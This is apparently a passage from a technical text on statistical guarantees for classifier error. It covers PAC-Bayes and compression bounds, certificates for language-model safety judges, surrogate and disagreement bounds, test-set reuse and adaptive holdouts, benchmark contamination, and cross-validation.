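PAC-Bayes theory deals with classifiers that draw a model at random for each prediction. The bound uses two probability distributions over models. The user fixes the *prior* P before seeing the training sample. The classifier draws its models from the *posterior* Q, which the user may choose by any method after seeing the data. The names come from Bayesian statistics, but Q need not follow from P by Bayes' rule.

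Let err_S(Q) and err_D(Q) be the average training error and average true error of models drawn from Q. Foong, Bruinsma and colleagues (2021), in *How Tight Can PAC-Bayes be in the Small Data Regime?*, give the bound in a form that holds with probability at least 1 − δ over the draw of m training examples, for every Q at once:

kl( err_S(Q) ‖ err_D(Q) ) ≤ ( KL(Q‖P) + ln(2√m/δ) ) / m.

- The left-hand side is the relative entropy from the Chernoff test-set bound. The limit on the true error is the largest value that satisfies the inequality.
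- KL(Q‖P), the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is the average of ln(Q(h)/P(h)) over models h drawn from Q. It is 0 when Q equals P, and it grows as Q concentrates on models that had little probability under P.
- The term ln(2√m/δ) depends on the confidence level. It is about 8.3 for 10,000 examples at δ = 0.05.
- The sample size m divides both terms, so the bound depends on the divergence per training example.

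The proof takes four steps.

1. Take any single model h. The average of e^(m·kl(err_S(h)‖err_D(h))) over all possible samples is at most 2√m, whatever h and D are.
2. The prior does not depend on the sample, so the same limit holds for the average over models drawn from P. By Markov's inequality, that average exceeds 2√m/δ in at most a fraction δ of samples.
3. For any quantity X that varies with the model, the average of X under Q is at most KL(Q‖P) plus the logarithm of the average of e^X under P. Setting X = m·kl(err_S(h)‖err_D(h)) turns the limit for P into a limit for every Q.
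4. Relative entropy is convex, so its value at the two average errors is at most its average value. Dividing by m gives the bound.

Step 2 fails if the user picks P after looking at the sample. If Q equals P, the user has learned nothing from the sample, so it works as a test set, and the bound becomes the Chernoff test-set bound with a slightly larger confidence term.

For a neural network, a common choice is to let P add Gaussian noise of size σ to the initial weights and let Q add the same noise to the trained weights. The divergence is then the squared distance between the two sets of weights, divided by 2σ². If training moves each of a million weights by 0.01, the squared distance is 100, and the divergence is 500,000 with σ = 0.01 and 5,000 with σ = 0.1. If the network with noise added makes no errors on 50,000 training examples, the upper limits on its true error are 99.995% and 9.5%.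 More noise gives a smaller bound, but only if the network still classifies the training examples correctly with noise of size 0.1 on every weight.

### Bits per example

The random draw from Q doesn't suit a company that releases one fixed model. If Q puts all its probability on a single model h, the draw always gives h, and the divergence is ln(1/P(h)). The result is the Occam's razor bound again, with relative entropy in place of Hoeffding's margin. If the prior comes from a code, each bit of the model's description adds 0.693 to the complexity term.

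Apart from the small confidence term, the limit now depends only on the training error and on the number of bits per training example:

| Bits per example | Limit with no training errors | Limit with 15% training error |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.7% | 19.5% |
| 0.1 | 6.7% | 31% |
| 0.39 | 24% | 50% |
| 1 | 50% | 71% |
| 2.7 | 85% | 93% |

With two classes, a compression bound cannot show that a model with no training errors beats random guessing once the model's description takes one bit per training example, because that is enough to write down all the labels. For a model with 15% training error, the limit is 0.39 bits per example.

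In *Tight PAC-Bayes Generalisation Guarantees for Large Language Model Judges*, Lamb, Torr and Rudner (2026) fine-tuned safety judges, language models that label another model's output as safe or unsafe. Each judge starts from a public model with up to 8 billion parameters. Training leaves these fixed and changes only an *adaptor*, a small set of extra numbers applied on top of them. In their most compact design, LoRA-GT, the adaptor can be as small as one number per layer, rounded to 2 bits, plus a single 16-bit scale for converting the rounded values back. For a model with 32 layers, that makes 64 + 16 = 80 bits. Telling a decoder where the description ends brings the total to 91 bits.

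Their smallest benchmark, Egida, has 792 training examples. With a training error of 15%, chosen here for illustration, and the confidence term that Lamb and colleagues use, the calculation is:

- complexity: 91 × 0.693 ≈ 63.1
- confidence at δ = 0.05: ln((2 + √1,584)/0.05) ≈ 6.7
- total per example: 69.8/792 ≈ 0.088
- largest p with kl(0.15‖p) ≤ 0.088: about 33.5%

An older design stores a separate scale for each layer, so the same 64 bits of weights need 512 bits of scales. The description grows to 592 bits and the limit on the error rises to about 65%, above the 50% expected from a coin toss. On a benchmark of 300,567 examples, the choice of design makes little difference, with limits of 15.8% for 91 bits and 17.0% for 592 bits.

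### From randomised digit classifiers to language models

In 2017, Dziugaite and Roy revived the field by adding Gaussian noise to the weights of small networks and adjusting the size and centre of the noise to minimise the PAC-Bayes bound. On a two-class version of the MNIST digits, the resulting bounds on the error were between 16% and 22% for networks with a test error of about 3%. The bounds applied to a classifier that draws new weights for each prediction.

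In 2019, Zhou, Veitch and others used the code length of a compressed network as the complexity term, still with some randomness in the weights. In 2022, Lotfi and others went further by training only a few directions in the space of weights, rounding the result, and using a prior that gives more probability to models with short descriptions. The 16.6% limit that Wilson cites for a CIFAR-10 classifier comes from that work and applies to the compressed classifier.

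The same group extended its work to language models in 2024. They trained only within a random subspace of a low-rank adaptor, a method they call SubLoRA, and bounded the compressed model's loss when predicting the next word or word fragment. The usual loss for that task is infinite if the model gives the right answer a probability of zero, so they capped it by mixing a little uniform probability into every prediction. The bound covers only the compressed model, and it does not limit how often that model answers questions wrongly.

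"Requential" coding shortens the description by encoding a training run instead of the weights. A student model generates candidate training examples, and a trained teacher model picks which ones the student trains on next. Anyone who has the student's starting weights and the list of picks can repeat the run and get the same student. Encoding a pick takes about as many nats as the divergence between the teacher's predictions and the student's, so examples on which they already agree take almost no space. The weights don't need rounding because the description doesn't contain them. The resulting bound applies to the student, not the teacher.

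### Safety judges

Lamb and colleagues trained five judges on four benchmarks, and their bounds apply to the rounded judge that a user would run. They bound both the rate of wrong labels and the Brier loss, the squared difference between the judge's stated probability and the correct label (0 or 1). LoRA-GT had the smallest bound in all 40 combinations of judge, benchmark and loss.

The LoRA-GT certificates bound the rate of wrong labels at 36.0% to 39.5% on Egida (792 examples), 25.8% to 30.5% on the OpenAI Moderation set (1,344), and 16.9% to 22.6% on BeaverTails (300,567). On BeaverTails, the measured test errors are only slightly lower, at 16.2% to 21.3%. Classification certificates are therefore informative even with fewer than 800 examples, in the sense that they are below the 50% error of a coin toss.

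The Brier certificates on Egida are less impressive. They run from 0.307 to 0.337, while a judge that always answers 50% has a Brier loss of 0.25. Lamb and colleagues count any certificate below 1 as non-vacuous, but these certificates do not show that the judges are better than one that ignores its input. With 1,344 examples, four of the five models have certificates below 0.25.

The certificates for ordinary LoRA, the standard way to fine-tune a language model with limited compute, were all vacuous, even on BeaverTails, which has 300,567 examples. The LoRA adaptors for BeaverTails take between 0.8 million and 28 million bits. The shortest takes 2.7 bits per example, which gives an upper bound on the error of about 93% if the training error is 15%.

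The complexity term does not count the billions of parameters in the starting model, which is valid as long as nobody used the certification sample to train that model. Lamb and colleagues are not aware that the developers did, but they cannot rule it out. They also fixed the system whose outputs the judges assess, so the BeaverTails certificates apply only to responses from Alpaca-7B.

### Reinforcement learning with checkable answers

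*Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Zhu, Alur and Kang, 2026) extends the method to models that learn from answers a program can check, such as solutions to maths problems or code that has to pass unit tests. It gives a lower bound on task accuracy.

A language model samples its answers with probabilities that depend on its trained weights, which complicates a union bound over models. Zhu and colleagues draw all the random numbers before running the model, one from the Gumbel distribution for every possible token at every step. At each step they pick the token with the highest sum of model score and random number. This chooses each token with the same probability as ordinary sampling does, but given the prompt and the random numbers, the answer is a fixed function of the model.

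They trained a teacher, a 4-billion-parameter Qwen model with an ordinary LoRA adaptor. They then trained a student with a far smaller adaptor to imitate it, and rounded each number in that adaptor to one of five values. The student kept 84% to 97% of the teacher's accuracy, and its adaptor was on average nearly 15,000 times as compressible. In four domains, with 439,000 to 2.5 million training prompts, the lower limits on the student's accuracy are 6 to 11 points below its measured accuracy and 9 to 51 points above the untrained model's. In three of the domains the complexity term is 7 to 8 points, which corresponds to 0.01 to 0.02 bits per prompt.

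The teacher, which is the more accurate model, has no guarantee. A theorem in the same paper would provide one using a small held-out set, because the complexity term disappears for a model chosen without looking at the evaluation prompts. With 4,096 held-out prompts and 64 sampled answers to each, the margin is 2.4 points at 95% confidence. Zhu and colleagues sampled the same number of prompts from the training set to estimate the student's accuracy, and it is less than 1% of their smallest training set.

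### Certifying the released model through a surrogate

Bazinet and colleagues start from the complaint that most bounds are about the wrong model. Let f be the network in use and h a *surrogate*, a simpler model that has a good bound of its own. Whenever f is wrong, either h is wrong too or the two disagree, so

err_D(f) ≤ err_D(h) + Pr[ f(x) ≠ h(x) ].

Estimating the second term requires only unlabelled inputs. The user counts disagreements on fresh inputs and applies the exact binomial bound, treating each disagreement as an error. The company with the image classifier probably has plenty of unlabelled images, so the method would suit it.

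In their experiments f was a convolutional network on MNIST, with a test error of 0.50%, or a ResNet18 on CIFAR-10, with 5.84%. The table gives the limits on the error rate of f at 99% confidence:

| How they certified the surrogate | MNIST | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Test-set bound, after training on a random part of the data | 1.8% | 17.4% |
| PAC-Bayes, with random weights | 4.8% | 28.1% |
| Description length | 3.5% | 35.1% |
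| Pick-To-Learn (a model that a small subset of the data determines) | 3.9% | 57.1% |

These limits hold for the unmodified network that a user would deploy. But the smallest ones come from applying a test-set bound to a surrogate, so they depend on labelled examples that were not used to train the surrogate. If the company has such examples, it can test f directly. The error rates measured on the 10,000 official test images of each dataset give 99% limits of 0.7% and 6.4%.

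The PAC-Bayes surrogate for CIFAR-10 also relies on held-out examples. Bazinet and colleagues trained a starting network on 60% or 70% of the training images, centred the prior on it, and computed the bound on the rest. The bound is valid because the prior does not depend on the images used to compute it. The divergence between the posterior and the prior was only about 1.6, so the posterior stayed close to the prior and the remaining images served almost as a test set. Similarly, the description-length surrogate for CIFAR-10 improved only marginally, if at all, after a first stage of training on half of the images.

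Any surrogate bound also has a minimum value, because if h errs more often than f, the two must disagree at least as often as the difference between their error rates. The description-length surrogate has a test error of 14.95%, so no amount of unlabelled data could bring that limit below about 24%.

Bazinet and colleagues bound a Huber loss, scaled from 0 to 0.18, for two language models that classify Amazon reviews. The upper bounds are 0.059 for DistilBERT and 0.152 for GPT-2. A classifier that gave both classes a probability of 50% would have a loss of 0.08, so only the DistilBERT bound is informative.

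The disagreement bound may be most useful when a company tests a model at full precision and then releases a version with 4-bit weights, as companies often do. The rate at which the two versions disagree on unlabelled inputs limits how much higher the released version's error can be. For the review classifiers, that limit was about 2 percentage points.

### A disputed bound for unmodified networks

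In *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Deep Neural Networks without any modification*, Than and Phan (2025) present a bound that needs neither compression nor a surrogate. They divide the input space into 200 regions and count the training examples in each. The bound is the training error plus a term that depends on these counts, the sample size and the confidence level. For 30 standard ImageNet classifiers with up to 645 million parameters, the upper bounds on error range from 30.0% to 55.9%, while measured test errors range from 11.8% to 30.1%. Random guessing among the 1,000 classes is wrong 99.9% of the time, so these bounds are clearly not vacuous.

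Bazinet and colleagues class Than and Phan's bound as vacuous. They computed it for their own two networks and got 86.6% on MNIST and 90.6% on CIFAR-10. Guessing is wrong 90% of the time on both datasets. This does not contradict the ImageNet result. Bazinet and colleagues did not try the bound on ImageNet, which has 1.28 million training images, while MNIST and CIFAR-10 have at most 60,000. Than and Phan report that the bound becomes vacuous below roughly ten thousand examples.

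A more serious problem than the size of Than and Phan's bound is that the term it adds to the training error does not depend on the model. Their limits exceed the training error by 36.7, 32.0 or 26.5 points, depending on how they drew the regions, for one network after another. But the theorem allows the model to depend on the training sample. In an experiment by Zhang and colleagues, a network learned 95.2% of the random labels on ImageNet. Its training error was 4.8%, so the bound would put its true error at no more than about 41%, or 31% with the best choice of regions. Its true error is 99.9%, because random labels cannot be predicted better than chance. Images with random labels are a legitimate distribution, so the theorem cannot be correct as stated for models trained on the sample. The error is probably in a step of the proof that treats the model as fixed while averaging over samples.

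All 30 limits are still above the measured test errors, since these networks are well trained and have modest gaps between training and test error. But the bound ranks the networks in the same order as their training errors. One vision transformer has the smallest limit, 30.0%, and a test error of 20.3%, while the RegNet with the lowest test error, 11.8%, has a higher limit. The best choice of regions also used the ImageNet validation images. With their labels, those 50,000 images give an exact 95% limit of 20.6% for the same transformer.

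### Direct contests with test-set bounds

Training-set bounds ought to do best when data are so scarce that every example held out makes the model worse. Foong and colleagues tested this on simple synthetic classification problems with one numerical input and 30 to 60 examples. For each type of bound, they trained a neural network on 80,000 such problems to turn a dataset into a classifier with as small a bound as possible. They then compared the bounds on 1,024 new problems at 90% confidence.

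The best PAC-Bayes bounds were slightly tighter than any Chernoff test-set bound, but the exact binomial test-set bound was tighter still, with 40% of the examples used for training and 60% for testing. With 30 examples, the test set has 18, and one error in 18 gives an upper limit on the error rate of 24.4% by the Chernoff formula and 19.9% by the exact calculation. On tests this small, that difference determined whether the test-set bound was tighter than the PAC-Bayes bounds.

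Foong and colleagues show why PAC-Bayes bounds have trouble closing this gap. Many of these bounds are special cases of one general theorem, and no bound from that theorem can be tighter on average than the formula above with the 2√m removed. Whether that shorter formula is a valid bound has been an open question since 2002. Even if it is valid, it reduces to the Chernoff bound, not the exact binomial bound, when Q equals P, so matching the exact bound would take a new method of proof.

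The test-set bound was the tightest, but its predictor had learned from only 12 of the 30 examples, and its true error was about twice that of the PAC-Bayes predictor with the same split. The PAC-Bayes predictor is the better choice here for accuracy, while the test-set one is better for a user who has to defend a stated error limit. Few users could repeat the experiment, since training such a learner takes tens of thousands of related problems.

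Lamb and colleagues ran a more practical comparison with their judges, holding back between 0.1% and 50% of the training data for the held-out bound. When they held back very little, the PAC-Bayes bound was tighter, by up to 27 points on Egida and 24 on OpenAI Moderation. The held-out bound became tighter at around 10% on these two benchmarks and at 1% on Aegis, which has 28,984 examples. On BeaverTails the two bounds stayed within 3 points of each other. The comparison favours PAC-Bayes a little because it used the Chernoff form for the held-out data, which is looser than the exact limit. If a judge makes 12 errors on 79 examples, a tenth of Egida, the Chernoff upper limit on its error rate is 26.7% and the exact limit is 23.5%.

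Another comparison, in the table, uses the test errors that Lamb and colleagues report for their largest Qwen judge, with exact 95% limits for the rate of wrong labels. The test sets have 196, 336, 1,925 and 33,396 examples.

| Benchmark | Training examples | PAC-Bayes certificate, LoRA-GT | Test-set limit, LoRA-GT | Test-set limit, ordinary LoRA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Egida | 792 | 36.0% | 20.8% | 15.9% |
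| OpenAI Moderation | 1,344 | 26.5% | 17.8% | 15.4% |
| Aegis | 28,984 | 17.8% | 16.5% | 13.1% |
| BeaverTails | 300,567 | 16.9% | 16.5% | 14.6% |

Lamb and colleagues report the LoRA setting with the lowest test error out of six, and the last column accounts for this selection. On every benchmark, the judge with no useful certificate has the smallest limit, because a test-set bound does not require a model with a short description.

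### Do the bounds save labels or explain generalisation?

One argument supporters make for training-set bounds is that labels are expensive and these bounds don't require holding any out for testing. Lamb and colleagues make this case for safety data, where datasets are often small.

Certificates save labels, but not many. On Egida, a held-out bound becomes tighter than the certificate with about 79 examples. Suppose a team trains an ordinary LoRA judge on the other 713, and the judge gets 8 of the 79 wrong, which is close to the error rate of the LoRA judges in the study. The exact upper limit on its error is then 17.6%, about half the certificate of the compact judge trained on all 792. Training on fewer examples would reduce accuracy a little, but using a compact adaptor reduces it more. The largest Qwen judge has a test error of 9.7% on Egida with ordinary LoRA and 15.8% with LoRA-GT.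 Saving labels is a good reason to use a certificate only if a team cannot spare even a few dozen, and with so few examples in total the certificates are weak as well.

The other defence, which Dziugaite and colleagues made, is that held-out error measures how well a model generalises but doesn't explain why. Lamb and colleagues object that two adaptors with the same held-out error get the same limit, even if one takes a thousand bits to encode and the other a million. They want to know which properties of a model make it generalise.

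Description length separates true labels from random ones, as in Wilson's argument. It also gives a reason to expect a low true error from a model with a short description and a low training error. The compact judges, for example, had most of their ability from the starting model, and about a hundred bits were enough to adapt it to a new set of safety rules.

A good explanation should also account for the models people prefer to use, and the evidence suggests that these bounds do not. Across all 40 combinations in the study of safety judges, ordinary LoRA has the lowest test error but a vacuous certificate. Certificate size follows description length in 39 of the 40, so ranking the adaptors by certificate puts the most accurate one last. When Lamb and colleagues chose among nine compact settings for one model by certificate, the average test error was 21.7%, compared with 20.9% when they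 chose by error on a held-out tenth of the data.

The LoRA adaptors may have short descriptions that nobody has found, in which case their success would have the same explanation. Wilson's view of deep learning suggests this, and better codes have repeatedly turned vacuous bounds into useful ones. But a vacuous bound is equally consistent with a model that generalises for some other reason, because the bound is only an upper limit and depends on the code the researcher chose.

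## When the held-out examples have influenced the model

People often use the test examples to choose a model, sometimes without noticing. The test-set bound then no longer holds. In published experiments, the effect on measured accuracy ranges from less than a tenth of a percentage point to more than ten points.

### Reporting the best of several candidates

Suppose the company trained 100 candidate classifiers, ran them all on its 10,000 test images and released the one with the fewest errors. Suppose also that every candidate has a true error of 2.5% and that their mistakes are independent. The upper limit from the test-set formula then has a 4.9% chance of falling below the true error for any one candidate, and a 99% chance of doing so for at least one of the 100. The released classifier typically makes about 212 errors on the test images, which gives an upper limit of 2.37%, below its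 true error of 2.5%.

If the company settled on all K candidates before testing any of them, it can apply the union bound, which here means computing the exact limit with δ/K in place of δ. For a winner with 200 errors and δ = 0.05, the limits are:

| Candidates K | Hoeffding margin | Exact margin | Exact upper limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.22 points | 0.25 points | 2.25% |
| 100 | 1.95 points | 0.50 points | 2.50% |
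| 10,000 | 2.47 points | 0.69 points | 2.69% |

Even a million candidates would raise the exact limit only to 2.85%, because the complexity term is ln K. For the 100 equally good candidates, the corrected limit on the winner with 212 errors is 2.64%, which is above its true error. K has to include every model the company would have released if that model had scored best, including failed experiments.

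The company could instead choose the winner on 5,000 images and compute the bound from the other 5,000, where K is 1. If the winner errs on 2% of the second half, its limit is 2.36%. That is lower than the union bound's limit when there are more than about five candidates, but the company would have only half as many images for choosing between models.

The assumption that candidate models make independent mistakes is extreme. Candidates trained on the same images tend to fail on the same test images, so a test set that happens to be easy for one is easy for the others, and picking the best candidate inflates its measured accuracy less than it would if their mistakes were independent. *Model Similarity Mitigates Test Set Overuse* (2019) offers this as one reason why popular test sets have lasted so long.

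### When each model depends on earlier scores

The correction for K candidates assumes that the company would have tested the same K models regardless of their scores. In practice, someone looks at the first score, changes a training setting and tries again. Each new model then depends on the earlier scores, and so indirectly on the test images. This is called *adaptive reuse*.

*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) describes an attack that makes a model appear better than chance after a single adaptive step. Suppose the two classes are equally common. An analyst makes 1,000 lists of random labels for the company's test images, has each list scored, and keeps those with an error of 50% or less. The final model gives each image the label that most of the kept lists give it. On average, a kept list is right only about 0.4 percentage points more often than chance on these images, but the vote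 combines these small advantages. The model's measured error on the 10,000 images is about 43%, while its true error is 50%.

The union bound for 1,001 fixed models gives a Hoeffding limit of about 45%, which is false. Depending on the test images, the analyst could have kept any of 2^1,000 selections of lists, each producing a different vote. A union bound over all of these votes has a margin of 19 points, which puts the limit at 62%.

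The same counting applies to any analyst who reacts to scores. An exact score on 10,000 images can take 10,001 values, so there are up to 10,001^99 possible sequences of 99 scores, and each might lead to a different hundredth model. Hoeffding's margin for that model is 21 points, compared with 1.95 points for one of 100 models fixed in advance. If the analyst learned only one bit per round, such as whether the model beat the previous best, the margin would be 6 points.

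Dwork, Feldman and colleagues (2015), in *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse*, show that an analyst can get a misleading score without trying to cheat. They generated 10,000 random variables and random labels for a training set and a holdout set of 10,000 examples each. The analyst kept variables whose correlation with the label had the same sign and a reasonable size in both sets, and combined the best 500 into a classifier. It scored over 63% on both sets, although no classifier could truly do better than 50%. Using the holdout set to check each variable, even as a precaution, made it useless for testing the classifier.

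The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) gives the traditional advice to keep the test set in a "vault" until the end of the analysis. A company that updates its classifier every month would need a new test set each time to follow this advice.

### Limiting what the scores reveal

Dwork and colleagues proposed a *reusable holdout*. The analyst can do anything with the training set but can use the holdout set only through an algorithm called Thresholdout, which handles each submitted model as follows:

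1. It computes the model's error on the training set and on the holdout set.
2. If the two differ by less than a threshold T, with some random noise added, it returns the training error. The analyst learns only that the model has not overfitted by much.
3. If they differ by more, it returns the holdout error plus random noise, and takes one unit from a fixed budget.
4. When the budget runs out, it stops answering.

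The noise makes the answers *differentially private*, meaning that replacing any one holdout example barely changes the probability of any sequence of answers. Because the answers hardly depend on any one example, an analyst cannot use them to tailor a model to the particular examples in the set. In the experiment with random labels, Thresholdout correctly reported accuracies near 50%. In theory, the number of models it can check grows exponentially with the size of the holdout set, provided that few of them overfit.

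The guarantee requires a very large holdout set. With the constants in the theorem, keeping 100 answers within 1 point of the truth takes about 140 million holdout examples, even if none of the models overfits, and keeping them within 5 points takes 5.5 million. Dwork and colleagues used 10,000 examples in their experiment and acknowledge that their settings were weaker than the proof requires. Their threshold of 4 points would be too coarse for the image classifier. If the classifier made no training errors and erred on 2% of the holdout images, Thresholdout would usually return an error of 0%.

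Blum and Hardt designed the Ladder for competitions, where entrants mainly need to know the best score so far. If a new model's holdout error is lower than the best published score by at least a step η, the algorithm publishes that error, rounded to a multiple of η. Otherwise it repeats the old score. A score between 0 and 1 can improve by η only about 1/η times, so there are far fewer possible histories of published scores, and the union bound over them is much smaller.

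With 10,000 images, 100 submissions and a step of 5 points, the theorem puts the published score within about 15 points of the lowest true error among the submissions. With 10,000 submissions, the bound widens to 17 points, whereas the corresponding bound for exact scores is vacuous. These worst-case limits are too wide to certify a 2% error rate. *Climbing a shaky ladder* (Hardt, 2017) added randomness to improve the rate at which the bound shrinks with the number of examples n, from n^(−1/3) to n^(−0.4).

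In a simulated voting attack on 4,000 labels, a version of the Ladder that sets its own step size showed only a small bias, while ordinary scoring gave estimates far from the true error. Blum and Hardt also ran it on 1,785 real submissions to a Kaggle machine-learning competition and got almost the same ranking as Kaggle. They suggest that many analysts behave like the Ladder without meaning to, since they only check whether the latest model clearly beats the previous best.

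This explanation is weaker for benchmarks that report many scores at once. *How Reusable Are Benchmarks with Richer Feedback?* (2026) studies leaderboards that must track the best model under every weighting of d criteria. Over a certain range, the extra test data needed for adaptive reuse grows exponentially with d. The paper also demonstrates simple attacks on snapshots of four language-model benchmarks.

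*Rip van Winkle's Razor* (2021) estimates overfitting to a test set after the fact, from the length of the shortest description that would explain the model to an imaginary expert who knows the field only up to when the test set came out. If 100 bits are enough to describe the company's classifier, and it made 200 errors on 10,000 test examples, a union bound over all 100-bit descriptions limits its true error to 4.2%. With 500 bits, the limit is 8.1%. These limits hold however often the company has reused the test set, provided it is honest about what the expert already knew. *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (2026) studies the link between compression and overfitting in AI agents that do machine-learning research.

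### How much reuse has hurt in practice

Researchers tuned models on the same CIFAR-10 and ImageNet test images for about a decade. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (*Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, 2019) built new test sets by repeating the original collection process as closely as they could, with 2,000 images for CIFAR-10 and 10,000 for ImageNet. Accuracy was 3 to 15 points lower on the new CIFAR-10 images and 11 to 14 points lower on the new ImageNet images. The best CIFAR-10 model's accuracy fell from 98.4% to 95.5%, so its error rate nearly tripled.

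Reuse of the old test images explains the drop in accuracy poorly. If it were the main cause, the newest models should have lost the most, because they came out of the most rounds of tuning on those images. Instead, the more accurate models lost less. Each additional point of accuracy on the old CIFAR-10 test set went with about 1.7 points on the new one, and the order of the models hardly changed. Recht and colleagues attribute the drop to slightly harder images in the new sets, which is a form of distribution shift. Their evidence does not rule out a small effect of reuse that was the same for all models.

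Kaggle competitions separate the two causes better, because Kaggle splits each test set at random into a public part, which entrants can score against repeatedly, and a private part, which decides the final ranking. In 2019, Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues analysed 120 competitions, some with up to 35,000 submissions, in *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*. They found little sign of overfitting to the public part. Among the top 10% of submissions in one large competition, public scores were about a point too high, and effects elsewhere were usually smaller. The exceptions had other problems, such as a public test set of 90 examples or about 4,000 brain recordings from only seven people. They suggest using at least 10,000 test examples to protect against the effects of reuse.

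The company should be careful with the phrase "less than one point". One point is small for a model with 55% accuracy, as in that competition, but it is half the error rate of a classifier that gets 2% of images wrong.

Fregonara, Viering and van Gemert (2026), in *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set*, measured the effect by training 36,000 models. They note that tuning on the test set is common, and that the official PyTorch example for ImageNet keeps the version of a model that scores best on the images used for reporting results. In each run, they tried 30 random combinations of training settings, then picked one winner by validation accuracy and another by test accuracy. Choosing on the test set raised the average test accuracy by 0.08 to 0.18 points on CIFAR-10 and by 0.20 to 2.81 points on three small language tasks. When every model was tuned on the test set, the ranking stayed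 the same on three of the five datasets, and one neighbouring pair swapped places on each of the other two.

The settings were random and did not depend on earlier scores, so this experiment measures the effect of picking the best of 30, not of adaptive reuse. Fregonara and colleagues acknowledge that methods that learn from earlier scores might overfit more. A long search can also overfit a validation set, finding settings that do better on it but worse on new data than settings already tried. *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* (2025) looked for this in existing studies and found that it did not occur in about 60% of searches.

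Hardt concludes in *The emerging science of machine learning benchmarks*, from the Max Planck Institute for Intelligent Systems, that model rankings replicate surprisingly well but accuracy figures do not. The main ImageNet-era architectures even kept the same order on a dataset that researchers designed to resemble ImageNet as little as possible except in size. Stable rankings help anyone choosing between models, but a company that has to state an error rate needs a stable accuracy figure, and the evidence for that is much weaker. Hardt adds that rankings on language model benchmarks are less stable, partly because nobody outside the developer knows what the models trained on.

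### Test items in the training data

Test examples can influence a model more directly if they are in its training data, which is called *contamination*. *When Benchmarks Leak* (2026) distinguishes exact copies of test items, paraphrases of them, and items drawn from the same source as the test. The company could cause a similar problem by assigning individual frames to the training and test sets at random. Its frames come in bursts of ten near-identical ones, so nearly every test frame would have a close copy in the training set. It should assign whole scenes instead.

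The 500 software issues in SWE-bench Verified come from 12 public code repositories that many model developers also use for training. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) reports a contamination test of three models, from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, in which another model repeatedly prompted each one about the tasks. All three could reproduce the original fix or exact details of the problem statement for some tasks. In one task, the tests required a parameter that the description didn't mention, and GPT-5.2's written reasoning showed that it had learned of the parameter from the software's release notes.

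OpenAI stopped reporting scores on the benchmark in February 2026 but did not estimate how many points contamination had added. Faulty tests, by contrast, lowered scores. Engineers reviewed 138 problems that an earlier model often failed and found serious flaws in 59.4% of them, about 82 problems or 16% of the benchmark. A model that could only use the task descriptions would struggle to score much above 84%, and the best score at the time was 80.9%. The measured error rate combined the effects of inability, faulty grading and memorisation, and a confidence interval cannot separate them. OpenAI recommended SWE-bench Pro as a replacement but later estimated that about 30% of its tasks are broken too.

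*On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025) measures the inflation by contaminating a model on purpose. The researchers trained one copy of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model on 15,000 clean examples, and another on 10,000 clean examples plus three copies each of six benchmarks. The clean model averaged 42.5% on those benchmarks and the contaminated model averaged 53.3%. The score on the AIME 2025 mathematics contest rose from 21.7% to 40%, but the score on another contest did not change. Accidental contamination is probably milder, although a large model may memorise more from a single exposure.

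If the company can tell which test images leaked, it can drop them and recompute the bound. Suppose a fifth of the 10,000 images had been in the training data and the classifier got all of those right. The 200 errors were then all among the 8,000 clean images, so the error rate is 2.5% and the upper limit is 2.81%. The company has to identify the leaked images without looking at which ones the classifier got right, since otherwise the classifier's results would influence which images stay in the test set.

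### Cross-validation and the retrained model

A company with few labelled images may not want to set any aside for testing. In ten-fold *cross-validation*, it splits its labelled data into ten parts, trains on nine, counts the errors on the remaining part, and repeats this until each part has served once as the test set. Every image then counts towards the error estimate, and each model trains on 90% of the data.

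Ten-fold cross-validation trains ten models, and the company usually releases an eleventh, trained on all the examples. The true error of the released model can differ from the average true error of the models that the same procedure would produce from other samples of that size. Bates, Hastie and Tibshirani (2021), in *Cross-validation*, prove that for ordinary linear regression the cross-validation estimate follows this average more closely than the error of the released model. If the company's sample happened to produce an unusually bad model, the estimate would largely fail to reflect it.

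The usual confidence interval is also too narrow. It treats the 10,000 results as independent, but each image is a test example once and a training example nine times, so the results affect one another. By the design-effect formula for clustered data, a correlation ρ of just 0.0001 between the errors on any two images doubles the variance and raises the standard error by 41%. The size of ρ cannot be determined from one round of cross-validation, and Bengio and Grandvalet proved in 2004 that no estimator of the variance is unbiased for every distribution. Bates and colleagues propose nested cross-validation, which repeats the procedure inside the training folds to measure how far its estimates are from the errors on data left out. Its intervals had about the right coverage in many examples where the usual ones failed.

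The same mismatch arises when a company tests a model and then retrains it on all its images, including the test images. More data usually helps, but accuracy also varies between training runs. Test accuracy had a standard deviation of 0.21 to 0.29 percentage points between runs of the CIFAR-10 models that Fregonara and colleagues trained, though part of that is due to the test images changing too.

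The company's simplest solution is to release the model it tested. If it prefers the retrained model, it can use fresh unlabelled images to bound the rate at which the two models disagree, as Bazinet and colleagues do with their surrogates. Suppose the models disagree on 300 of 100,000 new images. With δ = 0.025 for each bound, the tested model's true error is at most 2.29% and the disagreement rate is at most 0.34%. The retrained model's true error is therefore at most the sum of the two, about 2.6%, with 95% confidence.

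### Setting a threshold and keeping the guarantee

Some ways of adjusting a model with held-out data are valid by design. Suppose the company's classifier gives each image a score, and people look at every image that scores above a threshold λ. With a higher λ, they check fewer images but miss more of those that deserve a flag. The company wants to miss at most 10% of such images, and has 300 of them in a held-out set.

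The company might pick the highest threshold that misses no more than 30 of the 300. The true miss rate at that threshold would exceed 10% in about 55% of cases, because the company has set the threshold as high as this particular sample allows.

*Risk control* methods choose the threshold λ̂ from the data so that

Pr over the draw of the held-out sample [ R(λ̂) ≤ α ] ≥ 1 − δ,

where R(λ) is the average loss at threshold λ, here the miss rate, and α is the target. This is the same kind of statement as a test-set bound, except that the user fixes the limit beforehand and adjusts the model to meet it. As *A Gentle Introduction to Conformal Prediction and Distribution-Free Uncertainty Quantification* (2021) explains, it needs no assumption about the quality of the underlying model or the form of the distribution.

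Angelopoulos, Bates and colleagues (2021), in *Learn then Test*, treat each possible threshold as a hypothesis to test. For the company, one version of the method works like this:

1. List the thresholds in a fixed order, from the most cautious to the least.
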